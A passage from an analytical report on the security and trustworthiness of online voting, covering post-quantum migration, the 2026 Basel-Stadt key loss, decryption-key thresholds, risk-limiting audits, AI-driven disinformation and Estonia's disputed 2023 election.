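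Official assessments are calmer than the call for urgent action. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes three US agencies as saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics but denied an immediate threat to the public. These assessments are less reassuring for votes than for bank passwords, because people can change a password but can't change a vote that someone may already have copied.

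All these bodies recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers and does not share the newly found weaknesses. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic had also published a new quantum attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of those standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers judged that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The group expects the attack to improve, so it advises combining methods based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace.

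Installing the new post-quantum standards won't be enough for election authorities. The main ones cover key exchange and digital signatures, but a voting system also needs a shuffle and decryption proofs that work with its encryption, and those will take longer to build and review. In the meantime, authorities can add a layer of post-quantum encryption to the connection between voter and server, so that an eavesdropper has to break both layers. They can also keep names off published lists and delete the signed originals once the period for legal challenges ends. These measures don't help if an insider has already made a copy, and leaving names off the lists makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that only eligible people voted.

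### Publishing the code

Publishing source code lets attackers read it too, and AI lets them read it much faster. Recent experience still favours publication. Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish its code, and outsiders then found errors that the official audits had missed. Haines and colleagues argue that without the Swiss rules, the weakness in New South Wales would probably have gone unnoticed throughout the election.

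The terms of publication matter. Swiss Post offered access in 2019 under a confidentiality agreement that restricted when researchers could publish any flaws they found. Haines and his co-authors refused to sign it and used a copy that was circulating online.

Outsiders also need a specification, not just the code. Moscow published much of its code but no specification, so outsiders couldn't tell what the system was supposed to guarantee or whom voters had to trust. Gaudry and Golovnev considered this, together with the rushed changes before the election, the main problem. In France, the vendor published an incomplete specification, and Debant and Hirschi had to reconstruct the rest from more than 15,000 lines of deliberately obscured code. Belenios is the better model because its code is open and its developers update a detailed specification with every new version, according to PEPR Cyber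 SVP.

AI affects when authorities should publish the code and specification more than whether they should. If they release them a few weeks before an election, an attacker may find a flaw before officials can safely repair it. If they release them many months ahead, run the strongest available models on them and then freeze the design, reviewers have time to find errors first. Moscow allowed less than two months and was still changing its encryption two days before the vote.

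## Lost keys, outages and results that cannot be recounted

Proofs and voter checks can reveal that an online election has gone wrong, but they can't supply the right result. If officials lose a decryption key, nobody can read the encrypted votes, even if they are intact. If the voting site fails on the last day, some people never vote. Since 2021, elections in Switzerland, in New South Wales and at an association of cryptographers have failed in one of these ways, though none of the failures is known to have been caused by an attack.

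### Basel-Stadt's unreadable votes

Swiss cantons protect their online votes with two passwords, according to the Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026), which officials from five cantons wrote together. Before each vote, staff generate two random 50-character passwords on an offline computer. One belongs to the administrators who run the online vote and the other to an electoral commission that supervises them. Decryption requires both passwords and the keys of the servers that shuffle the votes, so neither group can read votes alone.

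Each group keeps its password on three USB sticks. A PIN unlocks them, and ten wrong attempts permanently erase the contents. Staff then open a test ballot box to confirm everything works. A 19-character password would be secure enough, but the cantons chose 50 characters so that nobody could memorise both passwords. This protects secrecy, but it also prevents anyone from typing the password from memory if the sticks fail.

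On Thursday 5 March 2026, three days before a federal referendum, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt discovered during a preparatory step that it might not be able to decrypt its online votes, according to a Federal Chancellery statement quoted in Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026). Staff could no longer access the administrators' password. The canton's spokesman, Marco Greiner, told Swissinfo that they had tried three USB sticks, "all with the correct code, but none of them worked". Other accounts mentioned only one faulty stick, and a member of the cantonal parliament, the Grosser Rat, asked the government which version was true.

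The canton warned the public on Friday that the electronic votes probably could not be counted. The electronic ballot box then held about 1,800 votes, 3.4% of all the votes received so far, according to Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt*. The final number was 2,048, so roughly 250 votes arrived after the warning. The canton kept trying to open the votes after voting day and delayed publishing its official result until 21 March, the last permitted date, but never succeeded.

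Only about 10,300 citizens abroad and 30 voters with disabilities could vote online. The federal results were clear and there were no cantonal questions on the ballot, so the missing votes did not affect any outcome. A closer result would have been a serious problem. If the two sides had been 1,000 votes apart, the losing side would have needed about 74.5% of the missing votes to win, which officials might have thought unlikely but could not have ruled out.

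One voter living in Alsace complained that the canton had violated her political rights. The cantonal government agreed on 17 March, but its ruling could not restore her lost vote. She appealed to have it also address her complaint that the state chancellery had breached its duty of care. The Federal Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal because she had already received the ruling she asked for, Inside IT reported in November.

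The public prosecutor opened criminal proceedings after police specialists found signs that raised an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, according to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* (2026). An initial suspicion justifies an investigation but is not a finding of fraud. The canton had said at first that there was no sign of manipulation by third parties. It also commissioned an external inquiry, whose findings the other cantons were still awaiting on 9 June. Online voting in Basel-Stadt was still suspended at the end of November.

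Basel officials stressed that the fault had nothing to do with Swiss Post's voting system. The political scientist Michael Hermann rejected that distinction, telling Swissinfo that a system should leave no room for such human errors. No system can rule out human error, but he is right that voters depend on the passwords and the safe as much as on the software.

### What the other cantons changed

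On 11 March the Federal Chancellery told every canton with online voting to re-examine how it protects its decryption keys. Graubünden, St Gallen and Thurgau had never had trouble with their USB sticks but decided to replace them. All the cantons now also store the administrators' password on the computer that staff use to set up the election. This machine stays offline, has an encrypted disk and sits in a safe that no one can open alone. Revised instructions require staff to confirm, at the end of the set-up day, that every backup opens. The cantons also checked who holds emergency keys and master passwords for their safes.

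The extra copy is the most useful of these changes, because a defect in one type of USB stick won't affect a computer's disk. It adds little risk to secrecy, since a thief would still need the commission's password. But the administrators keep both the sticks and the computer, so a fire or a dishonest pair of administrators could destroy all the copies.

The cantons concluded that their procedures work if people follow them, and that they had found no new kind of threat. They reached this fairly generous conclusion before the inquiry into the Basel failure had reported. Geneva's parliament still voted 78 to 8 to resume online voting with Swiss Post's system, possibly as early as June 2027, according to Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026).

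### A lost key among cryptographers

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many designers of voting protocols, lost the results of an election in 2025. It elects its officers and directors with Helios, the open-source system that offers cast-or-challenge. Three trustees each held part of the private key, and decryption required all three parts so that no two trustees could read anyone's vote.

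Voting ended in mid-November. Two trustees did their part of the decryption, but the third had irretrievably lost their key, which the association described as an honest human mistake. Helios still held an intact list of encrypted ballots, and members could confirm that theirs were on it, but no one could work out who had won. The association annulled the election, started a new one within days and replaced the trustee. It also changed the rules so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the votes.

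Rerunning an online election produces a legitimate result but doesn't recover the original one. A small association can hold the vote again in a month at little cost. A country would have to reopen its campaign and voter roll, and some people would vote differently the second time or not at all.

### The iVote outage of 2021

New South Wales had a different problem in its council elections of 4 December 2021. Far more people used iVote than in any earlier election, and the system could not handle the load on the last day. Some people who had applied to vote online did not receive their login details before voting closed. Better key backups or more trustees would not have helped, because these people never cast a vote.

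The electoral commission examined whether the missing voters could have changed who won. In most places there were too few of them, but in Kempsey, Singleton and one ward of Shellharbour the contests for the last seats were close enough for a few dozen votes to decide them. The electoral commissioner asked the state's Supreme Court to rule on those results. The court voided them in March 2022, and those areas voted again that July. The commission did not use iVote in the 2023 state election.

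The commissioner could make this estimate because he knew roughly how many people had been shut out and where they lived. Officials who can't establish how many voters an outage affected would have much more trouble defending any result.

### How many trustees should it take?

The IACR's new rule reduces the risk of losing a result and increases the risk to secrecy. Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing their key and a 5% chance that someone steals it, and that these events are independent. If decryption needs all three keys, the result survives only if nobody loses one:

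Chance of losing the result = 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

If any two keys are enough, the result is lost only when at least two trustees lose theirs:

Chance of losing the result = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

The first rule, however, protects better against theft, because a thief must steal all three keys rather than two.

| Keys needed to decrypt | Result lost | Secrecy broken, 5% theft risk per key | Secrecy broken, 10% theft risk per key |
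|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 5.9% | 0.0125% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.12% | 0.86% |

Requiring two of three keys makes a lost result about 50 times less likely and a breach of secrecy about 58 times more likely. Three of five does better than two of three on both counts, but it requires five people who will look after a key properly. The last column gives a rough idea of how AI might change these risks. AI could make it easier to deceive trustees or break into their computers, though it can't make them more forgetful. If the risk of theft per key doubles, a breach becomes about four times as likely with two of three and seven times as likely with three of five. Keeping keys on devices that never go online counters most of that increase.

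All these figures assume the keys fail independently, and Basel-Stadt shows how wrong that assumption can be. Its three sticks held copies of one password, so any one of them would have been enough. If each stick independently had a 2% chance of failing, all three would fail in only one election in 125,000. A shared cause is far more plausible, such as a defect in that type of stick or a mistake that affected all three when someone saved the password.

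Even a small risk of losing all the keys at once can outweigh the risk of losing them separately. If there is a 0.5% chance that a single event destroys every key, the chance of losing the result when two of three keys are needed rises from 0.12% to about 0.62%, and adding more trustees can't bring it below 0.5%. Authorities should therefore store the keys on different types of device, in different buildings, under different people's control. This gives thieves more places to target, but a thief who finds one key still needs another.

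### How paper recovers a result

A paper election doesn't depend on a single key. Losing one ballot box is serious for the people who used that polling station, but officials can still count the other boxes. Many failures only cause delay. In Milwaukee's August 2026 primary, a human error delayed the results, and experts who read the machine logs found no sign of tampering (Shur, 2026, *Milwaukee election audit logs show no evidence of fraud, experts say*).

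Paper also allows officials to correct a wrong count without knowing what caused it. They can recount every ballot by hand, which is slow, or begin with a risk-limiting audit, which usually needs only a small sample. Suppose a scanner reports that Smith beat Jones by two percentage points. If Jones really won, the scanner must have misread at least 1% of the ballots, because moving one vote from Jones to Smith changes the gap by two votes. Auditors draw paper ballots at random and compare each one with the scanner's record of it. If 1% of the records are wrong, the chance that 299 draws include none of them is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

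| Reported lead | Smallest share of wrong records that could hide a wrong winner | Matching ballots needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5% | 59 |
| 2 points | 1% | 299 |
| 0.2 points | 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all the ballots match, the auditors stop. If some don't, they draw more. If doubt remains, they count all the paper by hand, and that count replaces the scanner's. Real audits use formulas that tolerate a few harmless errors, so their samples are somewhat larger. The size of the electorate has almost no effect on the sample size, so auditing a large state with a two-point lead takes about as many ballots as auditing a county with the same lead.

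The audit works only if the paper shows what voters chose and officials have kept all of it safe. An online election fails the first condition because no voter has checked the votes that officials print or decrypt again. In Basel-Stadt and at the IACR, officials couldn't decrypt the votes at all.

### A verifiable scheme backed by paper

*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, a proposal from March 2026, combines checks by voters with a paper record they have seen. People vote on a machine in a polling booth, so this is not online voting. A lottery-style device draws a random number for each voter in plain sight. The machine marks an ordinary paper ballot with the voter's choice and prints a separate receipt listing every candidate with a number beside each name. The voter's own number appears beside their candidate, and numbers from earlier voters appear beside the others, so a stranger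 who sees the receipt can't tell whom the voter chose. The voter checks both papers and drops the ballot into a sealed box.

After the polls close, officials publish a list of all the numbers and the candidates they belong to. Voters can look up their own number and add up the totals without any cryptography. Officials also hand-count a random sample of ballot boxes as a risk-limiting audit, and if the discrepancy is too large, they hand-count all the ballots in the affected area. Voters whose number is missing or beside the wrong name can produce a receipt that is hard to forge, and credible complaints also lead to a hand count. The receipt is much better evidence than an online voter has when a phone shows the wrong candidate.

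The scheme also lets voting continue during an outage. If the machines stop, poll workers take the blank ballots out of the trays and voters mark them by hand. The machine can pull in only one ballot at a time, and it makes an audible noise when it does, so malicious software can't ruin the whole supply without anyone noticing.

The case for voters' own checks is weaker than the case for the paper. The proposal includes a worst-case calculation in which attackers control all the machines and phones and turn a 51–49 result among ten million voters into 49–51. Half of the 200,000 votes they change belong to people they know won't check. Each of the real winner's other supporters who checked carefully would have a 2% chance of finding their vote changed, so 200 of them would have a 98% chance of finding at least one changed vote. But attackers could get a bare majority by changing only 100,001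 votes. All but one of those could belong to people they know won't check, so voters' own checks would add almost nothing. The audit would still protect the result, because an official lead of two votes would require something close to a full hand count.

The scheme gives voters weaker protection from coercion in exchange for simplicity, and nobody has yet tried it in a national election. It would not help the citizens abroad and voters with disabilities who lost their votes in Basel-Stadt, unless they could reach a polling booth.

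### Is disruption likelier than altered votes?

Stopping an election is easier than changing its result. An attacker who only wants to stop it doesn't have to stay hidden, defeat return codes or produce a false proof, and can target the weakest part that the election can't run without. The most serious finding in Switzerland's 2026 public test concerned availability, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery considers a well-resourced attacker much more likely to keep people from voting than to change votes.

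Verification makes this difference larger, because it doesn't protect against an attacker who is willing to be noticed. In the earlier invented example with AI and strong checks, ten attempts to alter votes led to an expected 0.1 undetected successes per election. If the same ten attackers tried to disrupt the election instead, and one in five attempts worked, we would expect two successful disruptions. At least in a system with good checks, AI's effect on the number of attackers therefore matters much more for disruption than for altered votes.

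AI helps attackers with some kinds of disruption more than others. It can find programming errors that crash a server and write convincing messages to the staff who look after keys. It adds little to floods of traffic, and it can't physically take a key from a safe. A lost key or a busy last day has also ruined elections without any attacker, so authorities would need better recovery plans even if AI made no difference.

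In an election held by email, by contrast, there is no check on the ballots, so an attacker with a preferred candidate has more reason to alter votes than to disrupt the voting.

Disruption can also favour one side. Voters abroad may have different political preferences from residents, as may online voters from paper voters. If only the online votes are lost, the remaining votes can produce a different winner even though all of them are genuine.

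### Fallback voting that would limit the harm

The best fallback is another way to vote that people can still use after the failure is discovered. Estonia's Sunday polling stations provide one. Swiss online voting also ends a day before the polls close, at noon on Saturday, but that was little help to voters abroad in March 2026. Swissinfo reported that one of them asked Basel-Stadt for another way to vote as soon as she heard of the problem, and that the canton told her it was too late.

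Authorities could find such problems earlier by reopening a test ballot box during voting, with the same passwords and devices they will use for the real count. Staff would have to take the keys out of the safe more often, which carries some risk of loss or theft. One extra test, about two weeks before voting day, seems a reasonable compromise.

Election officials could also accept provisional paper ballots from people who have already voted online. Each ballot would stay in a sealed envelope with the voter's name on the outside, and officials would open the envelopes only if they had decided not to count any of the online votes, so nobody's vote would count twice. Voters abroad would need to have the paper ballot at home already, and the law would have to allow a few extra days for it to arrive.

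If a failure affects too many people for this to work, the law should state in advance when officials must hold the vote again, so that the decision isn't left to politicians who already know which side is ahead. A simple test is whether the number of lost votes exceeds the winning margin. Balthasar Glättli, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, said that an extremely close federal vote would have had to be repeated after the Basel failure.

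Ontario municipalities that have abolished paper ballots have the fewest options. They can extend voting, as dozens did in October 2018 when their vendor's service slowed badly on the last evening. An extension helps people who haven't voted yet if the service recovers, but it doesn't help officials count votes they have received and cannot decrypt.

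## False claims of fraud

An online election can also fail when officials count every vote correctly but much of the public doesn't believe the result. An attacker can cause this distrust without breaking into any system.

Attackers can mislead people about how or when to vote. If a false message told Estonians that officials had extended online voting to Sunday, those who believed it would miss the Saturday deadline but could still vote on paper. In an Ontario municipality without paper ballots, voters who missed the deadline this way would lose their vote. Attackers can also use a fake official site to steal login details or display invented results. Forged screenshots, server logs or videos can make it look as if hackers changed votes. Even a true report of a small fault can mislead people if a politician presents it as proof of fraud.

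Paper elections also attract false claims of fraud. *What citizens think threatens election integrity* (Bernhard-Rump) notes that misleading videos about ballot manipulation circulated around Germany's 2025 federal election, and that one party challenged the result and called for a recount. But anyone who can count can follow a recount of paper ballots. In an online election, a recount means running software on the same encrypted votes again. Few people can judge whether a proof of the shuffle is sound, so most have to trust an expert.

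Lack of skill used to limit false claims of fraud as well as real attacks. Someone forging a server log had to know what a real one looks like. AI can now write a convincing fake in minutes, and an expert may need much longer to show that it is forged.

### Trust after news of a cyberattack

*Cyberattacks Shake Voters' Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* (Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier, 2025) describes an experiment on how news of hacking affects voters. The researchers surveyed more than 3,000 people before and after the 2024 US presidential election and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a fictional but realistic news report of a cyberattack on election systems, another watched a similar report of an attack on unrelated infrastructure such as the power grid, and a control group watched something neutral.

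The cyberattack reports lowered trust in the election among supporters of both parties. Democratic voters, whose side had lost, reacted most strongly, and two-thirds of them were more sceptical about the result. Most Republican voters accepted that the election had been secure overall, but a majority of those who had watched cyberattack reports remained suspicious. Reports about attacks on the power grid also lowered trust, so an election authority can lose trust because of an attack on another organisation's computers.

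Belief in an accurate count fell nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among people who had voted by mail. Shandler and his co-authors think that using a machine made the threat feel more personal. If they are right, online voters might react even more strongly, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not assign people to a voting method, so machine voters and mail voters may have differed in other ways, such as where they lived. The essay gives no percentage points for either group, so readers cannot tell whether the difference was one point or ten. The results were still under peer review when the essay appeared.

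Another American experiment, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), gives a better idea of how large such effects are and how long they last. Participants saw a false rumour about election hacking. Some had first read a message, prepared with the help of AI, that warned them about such rumours, while the others had read a placebo. The researchers measured belief in the rumour before people saw it, immediately afterwards and when they contacted them again later:

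| Party | Message read first | Before the rumour | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Placebo | 18.5% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Democrats | Warning | 23.8% | 21.2% | 22.8% |
| Independents | Placebo | 37.2% | 41.1% | 33.9% |
| Independents | Warning | 43.4% | 36.9% | 37.9% |
| Republicans | Placebo | 68.3% | 78.6% | 71.4% |
| Republicans | Warning | 73.8% | 66.2% | 71.2% |

Without a warning, the rumour raised belief by about 10 points among Republicans and about 4 among the others. By the later survey, most or all of the increase had disappeared, and the warning's benefit had largely faded in all three groups. Small differences in this table mean little, since the groups already differed by about five points before anyone saw the rumour.

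A single false story therefore seems to have a modest and mostly temporary effect. People's existing beliefs matter much more, since Republicans started out about 50 points above Democrats. But the critical period of an election lasts only a few days, so a rumour that fades after two weeks could still lead people to reject the result or not vote.

Politicians' claims of fraud may divide people more than news of cyberattacks does. *Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* describes an experiment conducted after the 2018 US midterms, in which exposure to such claims reduced confidence in elections mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Donald Trump. The claims did not reduce support for democracy itself.

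### Estonia's disputed result in 2023

On the evening of 5 March 2023, with paper votes in from most polling stations, the Conservative People's Party of Estonia (EKRE) led the parliamentary election with 24.9% to the Reform Party's 20.3%. After officials added the online votes, Reform finished with 31.2% and EKRE with 16.1%, according to ODIHR (2023), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. EKRE's leader and other prominent candidates said their opponents had stolen the election through online voting.

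The swing had an innocent explanation. EKRE had encouraged its supporters to vote on paper, as ERR News' *Justice chancellor* noted at the time, so the online votes were bound to favour other parties.

People tend to distrust a late change of leader even when they have no stake in it. Lewis (2025), in *Election Tally*, summarises seven studies by André Vaz and colleagues, who showed British and American adults partial vote counts. Participants were more likely to suspect fraud when the eventual winner took the lead late. PsyPost's *A common cognitive bias is fueling distrust in election outcomes* describes one study in which participants watched a simulated count and then heard rumours that someone had rigged it. They found the rumours more believable if the winner had come from behind.

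Estonia made this problem worse by improving its protection against coercion. Because paper ballots cast on election Sunday now override online votes, officials must wait until the polls close at 8 p.m. to find out which online votes to discard. In 2023 they finished decrypting the online votes shortly before midnight, more than three hours later than in 2019. ODIHR criticised them for not explaining the delay in advance. A short explanation might have helped. UC San Diego's *Election Officials Can Boost Voter Trust in Delayed Results with Early Communication* describes a survey experiment with 10,000 Americans in which a brief message from election officials helped maintain trust when results were late.

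Officials had also made real mistakes. ODIHR found that they had opened online voting with an outdated voter register, so 63 people voted in their former districts. After officials told them about the error, 59 voted again, and officials cancelled the other four votes. Officials also found and discarded one badly formed vote during the count. These 64 votes were about 0.02% of the online total.

A more serious weakness was that nobody audited the removal of votes that people had replaced online or on paper. ODIHR warned that an insider who could alter the system undetected might have controlled which votes it removed. That is a good reason to audit this step, but it is not evidence that anyone tampered with it. The election authorities' current description of the process includes such an audit.

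EKRE's appeal also cited smaller incidents, according to the Supreme Court of Estonia's *Case number 5-23-20* (2023). For example, one voter's PIN didn't work, and a care home asked for an ID card so that a resident with dementia could vote online. Three voters couldn't verify their votes.

That last number is better evidence against a huge fraud than for one. Reform finished about 93,000 votes ahead of EKRE. If the two parties had really tied, someone would have had to switch about 46,000 votes from EKRE to Reform. If 5% of the affected voters had checked their votes and half of them had reported the change, officials would have received more than 1,100 reports. This calculation doesn't rule out a smaller fraud, or one by an insider who evaded the checks, but EKRE offered no evidence of either.

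### What the court and the observers decided

The Supreme Court did not rule on whether the count was correct or the fraud claims were true. Estonian law gives people three days from an act by election officials to challenge it, even if they learn of a problem later. EKRE's leader complained in time but then said that the complaint was his own, and the party's complaints arrived too late. The court had dismissed an earlier appeal because EKRE had not gone to the electoral committee first, as ERR News' *Estonia's Supreme Court rejects EKRE election complaint* reported.

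ODIHR considered the claims and called them unsubstantiated. It found that officials had organised online voting professionally and openly, despite some technical difficulties. Its team had only three experts and did not observe election day comprehensively, so its report is good evidence about how officials ran the system but not an independent recount. The official recount the next day gave the same result, and the justice chancellor said the audit reports showed no problems.

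The Supreme Court was more critical of the legislature. It said some of the mistrust came from technical glitches and human error, and some from how hard the system is to understand. Most of the rules were in orders by election officials, and even people with good legal knowledge could struggle to understand them as a whole. Parliament moved more of them into law in May 2024. ODIHR noted in a 2025 opinion that political divisions over online voting persist.

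Those divisions haven't driven many voters away from online voting. The online share of votes in local elections was 46.9% in 2021 and 45.8% in 2025, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Public Distrust in the National Government in Estonia’s 2025 Local Elections*. But these figures give little information about people who never trusted online voting and already voted on paper. ODIHR thought the fraud claims had damaged trust among a considerable number of voters.

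The argument about the 2023 audit continued for more than two years. In June 2025 the State Electoral Office published a comment on what the auditors had checked, and an election observer, Märt Põder, complained that it was false. The Supreme Court of Estonia's *Case number 5-25-13* (2025) denied his complaint because an individual cannot demand this kind of supervision, and did not decide whether the comment was true. It added that the electoral committee had the power to order a correction, and that voters need accurate, current information about how the system works.

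Politicians can also use genuine research to support their claims. After researchers at TalTech, a university in Tallinn, reported weaknesses in the system in 2025, the leader of the Centre Party said that even a "theoretical possibility" of altering results was a clear security threat (ERR News' *Research at TalTech raises questions about e-voting*). No election, including one on paper, is secure by that standard. Officials still have to respond to the research, because dismissing it along with the political claims would strengthen the sceptics' argument.

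### Suspicion after the Basel failure

The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt lost access to its online votes, and officials had no confirmed cause. A month later, the security researcher who writes Reversemode argued that three secure USB sticks would not all fail at once. He suspected that someone with physical access had deliberately entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves, and noted that opponents of online voting benefited from the failure. He led the rankings in Swiss Post's bug bounty programme, so his technical reasoning deserves attention, but he had not examined the sticks and had no evidence about who might have done it.

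Conflicting accounts of how many sticks had failed made speculation easier. The political scientist Lucas Leemann called the episode a significant setback that gave opponents a concrete example. Cantonal politicians were less discouraged, and several cantons have since decided to introduce or extend online voting. This evidence does not show what ordinary voters thought.

### How much AI disinformation reaches voters

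The amount of AI-made disinformation has grown. CSE, a Canadian intelligence agency, found only one case of generative AI targeting an election between 2021 and 2023. For 2023 and 2024, it counted 102 reported cases in 41 elections, or 27% of the national contests it examined. These included 60 campaigns that spread AI-generated disinformation and 34 known or likely networks of automated social media accounts. CSE could not attribute most of the campaigns, but it linked many of the rest to Russia and China.

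The volume of false content is a poor measure of the harm it does. CSE judged it likely that most foreign AI-generated content gains little visibility, and that popular commentators usually amplify whatever does spread, knowingly or not. Estonia in 2023 fits this pattern, as fraud claims spread there because well-known politicians made them. However, this is an expert judgement from January 2025, and CSE expected such content to gain more exposure as foreign actors improved their methods.

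A later review for the Alan Turing Institute, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), describes a wider range of AI misuse in the 2025 elections: financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and disinformation that was harder to debunk. Some political parties made matters worse, as did people who planted false material for chatbots to repeat. Such planted material could matter a good deal for online voting, because a voter may ask a chatbot for the address of the voting site. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that millions of people now use chatbots to find election information.

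Much of the evidence on foreign campaigns comes from threat reports by technology firms and independent monitors. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, describes these reports as a glimpse of how foreign adversaries are changing tactics. The reports can establish that a campaign existed, but not that it kept anyone from voting. To establish that, researchers would need to use voting records to compare turnout among similar people who did and did not see the false message.

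The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey in eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. This concern doesn't show that AI disinformation works, but people who expect fakes everywhere may dismiss a genuine statement from election officials.

There is strong evidence that AI has increased the supply of election disinformation, weaker evidence on how many people see it, and very little on whether it changes beliefs or turnout. Experiments on rumours show that false claims can change beliefs, at least briefly, but participants in these experiments had to look at the claims. AI may matter most in a disputed online election by supplying technical-looking evidence to a politician who already has an audience.

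### Does verification persuade people?

A 2025 survey study in the United States and Brazil found that warning people about false claims and telling them how officials secure elections raised confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, attributes this to the new facts people learned (Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025)).

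Results outside surveys are less encouraging. During the 2024 US presidential election, researchers tested a real information campaign on conservative voters in Texas. It did not raise turnout or general confidence in elections, or change beliefs about how often non-citizens vote illegally, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. People in a survey read the message because the researchers showed it to them, whereas voters at home can ignore it. For the same reason, Shandler and his colleagues may have measured a larger effect than real news of a cyberattack would have.

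The most persuasive facts also tend to be simple, which puts online voting at a disadvantage. In the Niskanen Center's *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don't concede* (2026), a researcher, Gaudette, points to basic information, such as that voting machines are not connected to the internet and that people from either side can object if they see fraud. Officials in an online election can't offer the first reassurance, but they can offer something like the second by letting rival parties appoint trustees or auditors. Where a paper ballot overrides an online one, they can also tell voters that.

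Audits face a similar difficulty, because the people who most need convincing are those whose candidate lost. *What Effect Do Audits Have on Voter Confidence* notes that supporting a losing candidate has long been known to reduce trust in elections. A 2023 review by the MIT Election Lab found that little was known about how reforms and official messages affect trust, and warned that polarised politics and partisan media may counteract them.

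There is even less evidence on whether checking their own online ballots makes voters trust the system more, and it is hard to interpret. Only about one in twenty Estonian online voters checks, and those who do may already have trusted the system more or less than others did. To test whether checking builds trust, researchers could invite a random sample of voters to check and later compare their views with those of voters who were not invited. An authority that already uses random invitations to catch malware could do this at little extra cost.

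Romanov, Cid and Leets (2025), who studied Estonian online voting, distinguish trust in the technology from trust in institutions. Mathematical proofs can justify trust in the technology for people who understand them. Everyone else has to trust whoever checked the proofs, so the choice of auditors probably matters more than the elegance of the proofs. Verification can also give sceptics something to cite, as the three failed checks in EKRE's appeal did.

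### Evidence officials should have ready

Officials can't know which false story will spread, but most stories about online voting make one of a few claims. They can prepare an answer to each before the election:

| Claim | Evidence to publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| The result changed suspiciously late | The counting timetable, and how online and paper votes differed in past elections | Before election day |
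| The voting application was altered | Its digital fingerprint, and instructions for comparing it with the published code | Before voting opens |
| Votes appeared or disappeared | How many votes arrived, and how many voters replaced, officials rejected and officials counted | With the result |
| Officials changed the count | The signed result, the proofs and a report by independent auditors | Within a day of the count |
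| A fault decided the election | What failed, how many votes it affected, how officials corrected it, and the winning margin | As soon as the facts are known |

Estonia could have answered some of these claims faster in 2023. The published code lacked adequate instructions for checking that it matched the application voters received. Officials published the results on Sunday night and confirmed them on Monday, but did not post the signed results file until Wednesday afternoon. Outsiders then had little more than a day to examine the file before the deadline for challenging the confirmation. ODIHR recommended explaining the timetable before election day, publishing complete documentation and making every critical step auditable.

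Election authorities can also avoid showing a misleading early lead by holding back the paper totals until the online count is ready, so that the public sees one combined result. They would have to announce this well in advance, because an unexplained delay could also cause suspicion. Polling-station observers should still be free to report their own local counts.

Some evidence must stay private. The State Electoral Office gave EKRE's leader several server logs but withheld others because they could help attackers or reveal personal data. Detailed ballot records can also expose how people voted, as Georgia's experience with AI agents shows. Instead of publishing such records, authorities should let experts the parties choose examine them under confidentiality rules and publish their conclusions. In 2023 the office offered to repeat the processing of the online votes so that auditors appointed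 by EKRE could check it. Authorities should make that offer to every party before voting starts, when nobody knows who will lose and all the parties have a reason to agree on what would count as proof.

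## How experts, courts and governments weigh the risk

Supporters and critics of online voting agree on more than they appear to in public. Even the developers of VoteSecure, the American phone-voting design, accept that no known technology fully protects a voter's own device from a capable attacker. The two sides disagree about how much risk to accept, for which voters, and what to compare that risk with.

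### Was online voting already too insecure?

The 21 computer scientists who signed the January 2026 Princeton CITP statement think so, and they reach that conclusion without mentioning AI. Several of them know the subject from breaking such systems. Halderman worked on the attacks in Washington and Estonia, and Teague found flaws in iVote. Their argument has five steps:

1. Attackers can change votes on the voter's device, on the server and, where staff print online ballots, on the election office's own computers.
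2. A very small number of people could therefore change any or all of the votes without detection.
3. End-to-end verifiability is supposed to expose such changes, but it relies on a checking app that few voters will use and that malware can corrupt.
4. A voter who does catch a changed vote can't prove it, so officials can't cancel the election.
5. Verification therefore adds no useful security, and no known or foreseeable technology can make online voting safe.

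The Washington and Voatz studies support the claim that attackers can change votes on servers and phones. The objection to checking apps applies well to VoteSecure but not to the Swiss system, where voters compare return codes with a printed sheet. A Swiss voter who sees the wrong code can withhold confirmation and vote on paper without having to convince anyone that the code was wrong. The statement doesn't cover return codes or any country that uses them, so its argument doesn't fully support its conclusion about "all" systems.

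The claim about foreseeable technology is a prediction, and other experts have been more careful. The US National Academies concluded in 2018 that no secure method existed yet but that people might well vote online in the future. A working group at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to draft security standards for online ballot return but decided in 2022 that it could not responsibly do so "at this time". The group's finding deserves extra weight because it went against the wishes of its funder. According to Verified Voting (2024), the money came from Tusk Philanthropies, which campaigns for every American to be able to vote by phone.

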